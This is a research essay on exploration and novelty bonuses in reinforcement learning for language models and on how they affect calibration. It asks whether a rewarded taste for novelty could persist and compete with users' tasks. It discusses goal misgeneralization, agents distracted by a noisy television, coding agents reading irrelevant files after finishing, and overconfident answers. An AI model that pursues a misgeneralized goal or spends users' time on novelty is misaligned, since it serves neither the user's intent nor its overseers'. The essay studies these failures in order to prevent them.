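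RLVR's effect on calibration depended on the test. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Ma and colleagues found a similar split on five mathematics benchmarks. After GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter model answered more accurately, and the ECE of its verbalized confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532, meaning that its stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

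They also argue that RLVR must produce overconfidence, because the best policy puts all its probability on a single text. But Lochab and colleagues proved that any mixture of correct texts gets the same reward.

### Calibration collapse and the perplexity bonus

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) use "calibration collapse" for a change they saw during GRPO training. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens it has written, and averaged it separately over the right and wrong answers in each training batch. Early in training, right answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones, but the gap shrank until it disappeared, so token-based confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was right. They did not compute an ECE or a Brier score, or ask the model how sure it was.

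Their remedy is a bonus for answers the model finds surprising. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to question $q$, the bonus is the logarithm of perplexity,

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q),$$

and the total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\right).$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $\omega_t$ is the weight of the bonus at step $t$. With the paper's settings of $\kappa = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$, and with $\omega_t = 1$, the bonus cannot exceed 1/3.

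| Answer | Average surprise per token | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Right, hesitant | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.30 | −0.70 |

The bonus is smaller for a confident error than for a hesitant one. An ordinary entropy bonus makes no such distinction at a given token position, because it depends on the whole distribution there, not on which token the model samples.

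With the perplexity bonus, the gap in perplexity between right and wrong answers lasted throughout training. Dai and colleagues explain this with a theorem that the bonus favours higher-perplexity answers among both the right and the wrong ones. But that raises perplexity in both groups, so the theorem alone does not predict that the gap will last.

The bonus is transient in their main GRPO experiment. They compared four schedules for its weight, and accuracy was highest with a staircase schedule, which keeps the bonus strong early on and then removes it abruptly. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 50.6% with this schedule, 49.7% with a cosine decline, 48.7% with a linear decline and 48.2% with a constant weight, the same as plain GRPO.

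GRPO's normalisation may help explain why gradually reducing the bonus's weight worked less well, though Dai and colleagues did not test this explanation. When every rollout in a group is wrong, as in the earlier batch of eight, the normalisation cancels the weight of a bonus added to the reward. The update therefore keeps favouring the most hesitant wrong answers until the weight is almost zero, whereas the staircase schedule ends this effect at once.

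### Entropy and overconfidence

A persistent entropy bonus also seems to reduce overconfidence. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using GRPO with entropy weights of 0.002, 0.001, zero and −0.001, the last of which rewards low entropy. They compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong answers.

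Before training, the model generally assigned higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The negative weight strengthened both changes, while the positive weights weakened them, the larger one more so.

Part of this result follows from the choice of measure. When a model samples at temperature 1, the average negative log-probability of its tokens estimates their entropy, so an entropy bonus lowers token-based confidence almost by definition. The narrowing gap between right and wrong answers is better evidence of poorer calibration. But the comparison covers only one model, and Jin and colleagues describe the link between entropy collapse and miscalibration as a potential correlation.

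Neither study reports an ECE or a Brier score after an exploration bonus has been annealed. Jin and colleagues kept each entropy weight fixed. The caption of Dai and colleagues' perplexity plot does not identify the schedule, but their settings specify the staircase schedule, so the plot probably includes steps after they removed the bonus. If it does, it suggests that some benefit can outlast the bonus, at least on training questions and in token-based confidence. The long-run results for the declining entropy schedules described earlier cover only accuracy, so they do not show whether a calibration benefit lasts either.

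### Different methods and different answers

A model can vary its methods without becoming less confident in its answer. Suppose 99% of a model's attempts at an integral use substitution and reach the same answer. An incentive then makes the model use substitution and integration by parts equally often. If both methods lead to that answer as reliably as before, agreement stays at 99%. If answers with that much agreement are right on only 70% of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE), with agreement as the measure of confidence, stays at 0.29. A deployed model can therefore be overconfident even if its developer kept a persistent objective for varied methods.

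Using varied methods does improve calibration when the methods make different mistakes. Suppose substitution fails on 30% of questions and integration by parts fails on a different 30%. If a model always uses substitution, its attempts always agree but are right only 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.30. A model that chooses evenly between the methods is also right 70% of the time. But on the 60% of questions where one method fails, each answer appears in half of the model's attempts and is right half the time. On the other 40%, its attempts all agree and are all right. Agreement matches accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0. If both methods made the same mistakes, using both would not improve calibration.

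Variety among final answers lowers agreement, but this improves calibration only if agreement falls where the model is likely to be wrong. In the next example, the model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and its confidence on each question is the share of attempts that give that answer.

| | Share on the 70 questions | Share on the 30 questions | ECE | Brier score | Single attempts that are right, at least |
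|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive, or only varied methods | 99% | 99% | 0.29 | 0.294 | 69% |
| More varied answers everywhere | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 49% |
| Still more varied answers everywhere | 40% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.300 | 28% |
| More varied answers only where the common one is wrong | 99% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.027 | 69% |

The second row has a perfect ECE, but agreement doesn't show which answers are wrong, and someone who asks once gets a right answer much less often. The last row has a slightly worse ECE but is far more useful. Song and colleagues' batch penalty resembled the last row in one respect, because it increased the number of different answers on unsolved training questions but not on solved ones. They did not test whether this makes agreement a better guide to correctness on new questions, where the model has no checker to identify the ones it can solve.

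#### What the objectives favour under uncertainty

The formulas for the best policy show whether a variety incentive would make agreement match accuracy. Suppose a model cannot tell which of two answers is right, and the first is right on 70% of such questions and the second on the other 30%. Under the task reward alone, the best policy always gives the first answer, so agreement is 100% although accuracy is only 70%.

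An entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$ gives the first answer a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4/\lambda}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the first answer's share is 98%, and at the more usual 0.001 it is practically 100%. A weight of about 0.47 would bring it to 70%. But if the first answer were right 90% of the time, the same weight would give it a share of only 85%, so no single weight makes agreement match accuracy in both cases.

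Inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the answer's current probability, does better in theory. Its best policy gives answers in proportion to their expected rewards, so the shares are 70% and 30%, as calibration requires. Its objective, $\sum_i r_i\ln p_i$, is also the logarithmic score, a standard score for probability forecasts. But someone who asks only once is less likely to get a right answer, since the chance falls from 70% to 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Sinha and colleagues do not report results on calibration.

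### Rewarding calibration directly

A model can avoid this cost by giving its best answer every time and stating how likely that answer is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues train for this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, claiming 99% confidence earns 0.41 on average and claiming 70% earns 0.49.

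Under this reward, a model does better by guessing honestly than by giving an answer it knows is wrong and claiming zero confidence. The deliberate error earns 0. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model says so, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so an honest guess with a 30% chance earns 0.09 on average. This result depends on the Brier score. With the logarithmic score in its place, the same guess would earn about −0.31 on average, and the deliberate error would earn more.

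The table compares models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the reward. When the researchers prompted the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. On the other datasets, the RLCR model's average ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question.

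#### Successors from 2026

Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two rewards makes them interfere. If confident answers are more often right, training for accuracy also raises confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it. Their method, DCPO, therefore applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the stated confidence. Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, and RLCR reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. GRPO scored 60.4% normally but 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, so the fairest estimate of RLCR's accuracy loss is about one point.

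DCPO's confidence reward can itself encourage overconfidence. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's success rate with the rollout's own result. If the success rate is 70% and the two parts count equally, the target is 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell whether its answer is right does best by claiming 85%, because an absolute penalty favours the median target, whereas a squared penalty would favour the mean, 70%.

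Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a case where variety does help. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they sampled stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers. Low confidence levels, like rare solutions, therefore seldom appear in a group of rollouts, so training can rarely reinforce them, even when they would be accurate.

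When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Ma and colleagues started from the same model and measured a much higher AUROC after RLCR than before it (0.753 against 0.609). The reason for the disagreement is unclear. To help reinforcement learning find accurate confidences, Wang, Luo and colleagues first make the model's stated confidences more varied by fine-tuning it on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. They report better calibration and AUROC with five different confidence rewards, at similar accuracy.

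Other successors change how the model produces its confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the sampled number with a value computed from the model, so training can use the calibration error to adjust the parameters directly instead of through a reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as after the answer.

Developers can also reward variety and calibration together. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, one response gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. In programming tasks, by contrast, several different programs can all be correct, so the model can be highly confident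 in each.

On a medical dataset, the lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 in sets of separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the first diagnosis on each list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. On the programming tasks, the average number of correct programs per set rose from 0.89 to 1.38, and the share of first programs that were correct rose from 27% to 48%.

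## Whether rewarding novelty teaches a model to seek it

A model trained with an exploration bonus might keep exploring after deployment, when exploring is no longer rewarded. Whether this matters to a user depends on the kind of exploring. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer over many turns, has to fix a failing test in a large program.

The agent might choose at random among good options, writing each of two equally sound repairs about half the time. It might seek information to help with the task, for example by opening an unfamiliar settings file that could contain the cause of the failure. Or it might seek novelty for its own sake and keep opening unfamiliar files after the test passes.

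Seeking information and seeking novelty can look the same while the task is unfinished. If opening a file takes one minute and has a 30% chance of saving ten, the expected saving is three minutes, so an agent that cares only about the task will open it. Once the test passes, opening the file can't save any time, so only an agent that values novelty itself has a reason to do it. The essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* makes a similar distinction for people. Most people value truth because it lets them make useful predictions, but a child may learn about dinosaurs out of love for them.

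The worry about exploration bonuses concerns novelty for its own sake, and it rests on four premises:

1. Developers reward novelty across many kinds of task.
2. The model learns a general tendency to seek novelty, not a separate behaviour for each task.
3. The tendency survives when the developers remove the bonus.
4. It then competes with what the user wants.

### How widely developers reward novelty

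The published bonuses cover a narrow range of tasks. Song and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Punjwani and Goldblum all trained on mathematics. The recipes for Magistral and Skywork-OR1 contained no novelty bonus. Companies may use different training methods that they do not describe, but the public record gives the first premise little support.

Some bonuses also apply only to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) stores a numerical summary of each earlier answer to a question and rewards a new correct answer for differing from the earlier ones and from others in its group. Punjwani and Goldblum also require correctness. They give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, however large the bonus.

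A model can still gain by taking risks under this rule. Suppose a familiar method succeeds 90% of the time and earns no bonus, while an unfamiliar one succeeds 60% of the time and earns a bonus $b$ when it does. The average rewards are

$$0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6(1+b) - 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.6b.$$

If $b$ is greater than 1, the unfamiliar method earns more reward even though it fails four times as often. A cap on the bonus limits this effect. Under Dai and colleagues' cap of a third, a more surprising method can earn more reward only if its success rate is less than about 17 percentage points lower.

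### What the model can observe

A model can learn the rule "do what is new" only if it can tell what is new. The following argument is inferred from how the bonuses work, not from experiments.

When a policy answers a question, it has only the prompt and the text it has written so far. It has no access to the other rollouts in its batch, Song and colleagues' counts of earlier answers, or the store of summaries in *ExTra*. The counts and summaries are kept in the training program.

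Under Song and colleagues' batch penalty, the best it can do is therefore to choose at random. If the policy gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the batch contains $n$ independent rollouts, the expected penalty on each one is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i p_i^2.$$

With two possible answers and eight rollouts, the average penalty is 0.875 if the policy always gives the same answer and 0.44 if it gives each answer half the time. The policy cannot lower the penalty further by avoiding the other rollouts' answers, because it generates each rollout without access to the others.

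The historical bonus moves probability towards answers that have been rare so far in training, and these answers change as training continues. The search for novelty takes place in the training program, which keeps the counts, while the policy at any moment is only a distribution over answers. Counting and updating stop when training ends, so nothing continues to push the policy towards answers it has not tried.

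This argument has gaps, because pretraining gives a model information about which methods are unusual in human writing. If conventional answers have the highest counts, the model could learn the rule "use an unconventional method" without access to the counts.

The perplexity bonus also differs from the counts because it depends on the probabilities the model assigns to its own text. Dai and colleagues call this actor curiosity, meaning the model's uncertainty about its own actions. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to the name. They argue that such a signal measures how varied the model's output is, whereas curiosity requires predicting how the environment will respond and choosing actions that improve those predictions.

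An agent that works over many turns has a record of what it has already done. For example, a coding agent's context shows which files it has opened. If developers rewarded it for opening new ones, the rule "open a file you have not opened" would earn the bonus in any project.

| What the bonus depends on | Whether the model can tell what is new | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of answers over training | No | Varied answers, or methods that are unusual in human writing |
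| Other answers in the batch | No | Random choice |
| The model's own perplexity | Partly, from its own token probabilities | Less predictable text |
| Places or files not yet visited in a long task | Yes, from its record of earlier turns | Going where it has not been |

The second premise is therefore more plausible for agents with the last kind of bonus than for models that answer one mathematics question at a time.

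### Whether a general tendency would form

A model that can tell what is new might still not learn a general rule of seeking it. Training by reward often doesn't determine which of several goals an agent will pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

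In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward, even when extra keys were useless. A model could similarly learn to value unfamiliar methods because they had often led to correct answers.

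Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

These agents were small networks trained from scratch on arcade games. The evidence from language models is much weaker. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) relays a conjecture about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The model competently answered questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes, possibly because it had learned a broader goal than they intended. The paper calls the example speculative.

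Novelty also differs from the coin example because a developer who uses a novelty bonus is rewarding novelty itself, whereas nobody rewarded the CoinRun agent for running to the right. A model that learned to seek novelty would have learned part of the objective correctly, and its goal would become mistaken only when the developer removed the bonus.

#### What a reward reinforces

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to doubt that a model will come to want whatever its developers reward. He argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations but need not make the agent want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no history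 of acting to get the button pressed.

By the same argument, a novelty bonus strengthens whatever the model was computing when it produced an unusual answer. On a geometry problem, that might be a habit of introducing coordinates, which has nothing to do with novelty. But a reasoning model writes out many intermediate thoughts, and GRPO makes every token of a well-scored rollout more likely. If rollouts that earn the bonus often contain a sentence such as "let me try something unusual", training will reinforce that sentence too. It could do so across many subjects, whereas it would reinforce the use of coordinates only in geometry. Turner makes a similar point about reward itself, that a broad range of tasks could strengthen a general way of thinking more than any skill useful for only one task.

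The first commenter on the essay partly agreed, accepting that no single goal is likely to describe a trained policy completely, but noted that developers use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. So if training selects strongly for the bonus, and seeking novelty is the simplest way to earn it everywhere, a general tendency to seek novelty becomes more likely, however the individual updates work. Other critics objected that the essay's argument does not fit systems that plan by predicting reward.

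Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. GRPO belongs to the same family, so his argument applies to most RLVR. But every reasoning model starts from a pretrained language model, and he says this changes the initial computations in ways he has not analysed.

#### An experiment on transfer

The closest experimental evidence on language models concerns useful curiosity rather than novelty for its own sake. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution to each task where an agent was likely to come across it, such as in a file called solution.sh in its working folder. They recorded how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened or used it.

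They fine-tuned one model on two different kinds of task and tested both versions on each.

| Runs in which the agent used the planted solution | Fine-tuned on terminal tasks | Fine-tuned on software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 50.3% | 47.5% |
| Software repairs | 14.8% | 21.5% |

Each version did better on the kind of task it was trained on, and Engländer and colleagues conclude that curiosity does not transfer between domains. The table supports only a weaker claim, because the difference on terminal tasks is small and the software results come from a single training run. There is also no score for the model before fine-tuning, so some curiosity could have carried over in both directions. The researchers trained on examples of successful work, without a novelty bonus. The results are better explained by a habit tied to the training tasks than by a general drive, but they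 do not rule out a general drive.

### Whether the tendency would outlast the bonus

When a developer removes the bonus and continues training, the task reward discourages novelty-seeking only to the extent that it makes the model fail more often. In the simplified gradient model from earlier sections, let $q$ be the share of attempts in which the model takes an unneeded detour, and $\delta$ the amount by which the detour lowers its success rate. Then

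$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -2\delta\,q^2(1-q)^2.$$

A detour that lowers success by 50 percentage points falls from half of all attempts to a tenth in about 13 units of time. One that lowers success by a single point takes about 660 units to fall as far, and one that never affects success does not decline. A coding agent that always fixes the test and then reads ten irrelevant files would therefore lose no reward if the reward checks only the test. A penalty for length or running time would discourage the extra reading.

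Langosco and colleagues found that a learned goal can withstand some contrary evidence. They trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These other agents still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large. The reward stayed the same throughout training for all the agents, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer withdraws part of it.

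An older experiment on curiosity comes close to testing this. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained game-playing agents only with a reward for reaching situations they could not predict. Agents that had trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. made faster progress on the next level, which looked similar. The advantage was weaker on a level with night-time colours, where one of the two versions tested showed none. But these agents, too, were still earning the curiosity reward on the new levels. The results therefore show that skills learned through curiosity can transfer, but not whether an agent would keep exploring without the reward.

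### Whether it would compete with the user's goal

Burda and colleagues also showed that curiosity can interfere with a task. Their agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the last. It never found the goal with the task reward alone, but it usually learned to reach it every time when a curiosity reward was added. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

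The television keeps attracting the agent because learning cannot make a random channel predictable. If an agent's reward is its surprise, $-\ln p$, and a television has 100 equally likely channels, even an agent that knows the exact probabilities earns an average of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, for each change of channel. If the bonus is multiplied by 0.01, as Burda and colleagues did in some of their games, 22 changes earn more than a task reward of 1. Their experiments measured surprise differently and rescaled it, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

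One remedy rewards the agent for improving its predictions rather than for being surprised. A random channel then gives no reward, because the agent's predictions never improve. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Another remedy ignores anything the agent cannot affect, but it fails if the agent can change the channel. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several curiosity rewards in a grid where half the squares show random images.

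The web could distract a language-model agent rewarded for novelty as the television did in the noisy-television experiment, since another search will nearly always return an unfamiliar page. That experiment kept the novelty bonus on throughout, so it supports the claim that a novelty reward can compete with a task but doesn't test whether an agent keeps seeking novelty after the reward is removed.

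The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested had the opposite problem, in that they often ignored solutions they found. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, agents read documentation of a command that would return the complete solution in more than 90% of runs, but used it in fewer than 7%. On terminal tasks, they came across a planted solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. When agents ignored the solution, their reasoning usually didn't mention it at all, so they probably weren't avoiding it because they suspected a trap. Agents were more likely to investigate when they reasoned more and had fewer specialised tools. Three attempts to train the habit directly failed, including one that removed and restored files partway through a task.

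Given these results, excessive curiosity seems unlikely to be a problem for the models tested, although an agent can overlook a useful file and still waste time on useless ones. Engländer and colleagues do not attribute the agents' behavior to the presence or absence of an exploration bonus.

#### A direct test

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave a reasoning model a novelty bonus, removed the bonus, and then checked whether the model sought novelty at the expense of a new task. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test that researchers could adapt. Researchers would offer an agent several actions of similar value for the task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. They would then switch off the curiosity signal and check whether the preference disappears.

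To test whether a bonus still makes a model seek novelty after the bonus is removed, researchers could compare a model that once had the bonus with one that never did. Each model could open a file it had already read or a new one, both irrelevant to its task, with a small penalty for opening either. A model that chose at random would open each about equally often, while one that sought only useful information would open neither. If the model that once had the bonus kept opening the new file despite the penalty, and the other model did not, the bonus would be the likely cause. The researchers would need several training runs of each kind, and test tasks unlike those used in training.

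### The case for lasting curiosity

Some researchers argue that a permanent taste for novelty can serve the designer's own goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a designer wants from the reward the agent receives. In their optimal-reward framework, the best reward function is the one that leads to the best results by the designer's measure $F$:

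$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Here $h_r$ is everything that happens over the lifetime of an agent with reward $r$, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. The reward $r^{*}$ need not equal $F$.

The two can differ when the agent has limited abilities. Suppose a robot in a corridor can plan only one move ahead, and the only food is five rooms away. If its only reward is for food, it has no basis for choosing one move over another. An added reward of 0.1 for entering a new room leads it down the corridor to the food. A robot that could plan five moves ahead would do just as well without the added reward.

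*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) lists limits on memory, computing power and training data as reasons to choose a reward that changes which policy is best. Potential-based shaping cannot provide such a reward because it leaves the best policies unchanged. The paper's method adjusts an added reward during training so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) lets the added reward depend on the agent's whole history, so the reward can in principle encourage exploration early in the agent's lifetime and stop once the agent has learned about its surroundings.

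The framework justifies curiosity only as far as it improves results by the designer's measure. An agent on a months-long research project may be unable to estimate the value of an odd observation, so a persistent tendency to investigate could help it, while an agent fixing one failing test has less to gain. If the designer's measure ignores the user's time and money, a reward that scores well on it may still serve the user poorly.

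Elon Musk made a broader case for curiosity when he launched xAI in 2023. He proposed building a "maximally curious" AI, which he argued would favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Scott Alexander argued against the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), but credited Musk with real concern about the dangers of AI.

One weakness of the proposal is that an AI could find something interesting without caring about its welfare. A biologist may find mice fascinating and still dissect them. The proposal also assumes that developers can give an AI the intended form of curiosity. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, argues that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after it was instructed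 not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The episode shows that instructions can have unintended effects, but it involved no reward for curiosity. The inference about what a model can observe also suggests that a bonus based on counts or batches may produce varied answers without making the model curious.

### Designs that limit the side effect

A developer may want a novelty bonus to make a model explore during training without teaching it to keep seeking novelty. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert a novelty bonus so that it leaves the best policies unchanged. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the method in effect subtracts all the bonuses the agent has collected at the last step of an episode. Ignoring discounting, an agent that earned 0.1 for each of six new rooms loses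 0.6 at the end. The bonuses can guide the agent's early learning, but a policy that visits extra rooms gains nothing overall from them.

In two small test environments, Forbes and colleagues found that this conversion stopped agents from settling on inferior policies and could speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends it to any added reward in tasks that end. As with other shaping rewards, the guarantee does not rule out a leftover habit of seeking novelty if training stops early. Under GRPO, the bonuses and the final deduction would also cancel before they could affect the search.

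Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), from *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), trains two policies in alternation. One learns from the task reward plus a novelty bonus, and the other from the task reward alone. EIPO compares their task performance and adjusts a weight, $\alpha$, on the task reward. If the policy trained with the bonus succeeds 70% of the time and the other 90%, $\alpha$ rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. This limits harm to the task score, but the bonus can keep its influence if it does not lower that score. EIPO therefore does not discourage novelty-seeking that leaves the score unchanged, such as reading irrelevant files after the test passes.

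Punjwani and Goldblum give the bonus only to explorer models and deploy a separate student model. In each round, the student imitates up to 500 of the explorers' solutions, using the shortest acceptable correct one for each problem, and then trains on correctness alone. The next round's explorers start from this student, and the weight of the bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, five mathematics benchmarks | Average pass@1 |
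|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4% |
| DAPO | 45.6% |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus added directly | 45.1% |
| Separate explorers and student | 51.8% |

All three trained versions used the same number of reinforcement-learning updates. Over the four rounds, the student's solutions became almost as varied in meaning as the explorers', while its wording became less varied. The student therefore picked up some of the explorers' range of strategies without receiving the bonus. It could pick up a tendency to seek novelty in the same way if the selected solutions contained sentences about trying something unusual. Choosing the shortest solution probably removes many such sentences, but Punjwani and Goldblum, who measured accuracy and variety, did not test whether the student had learned to seek novelty.
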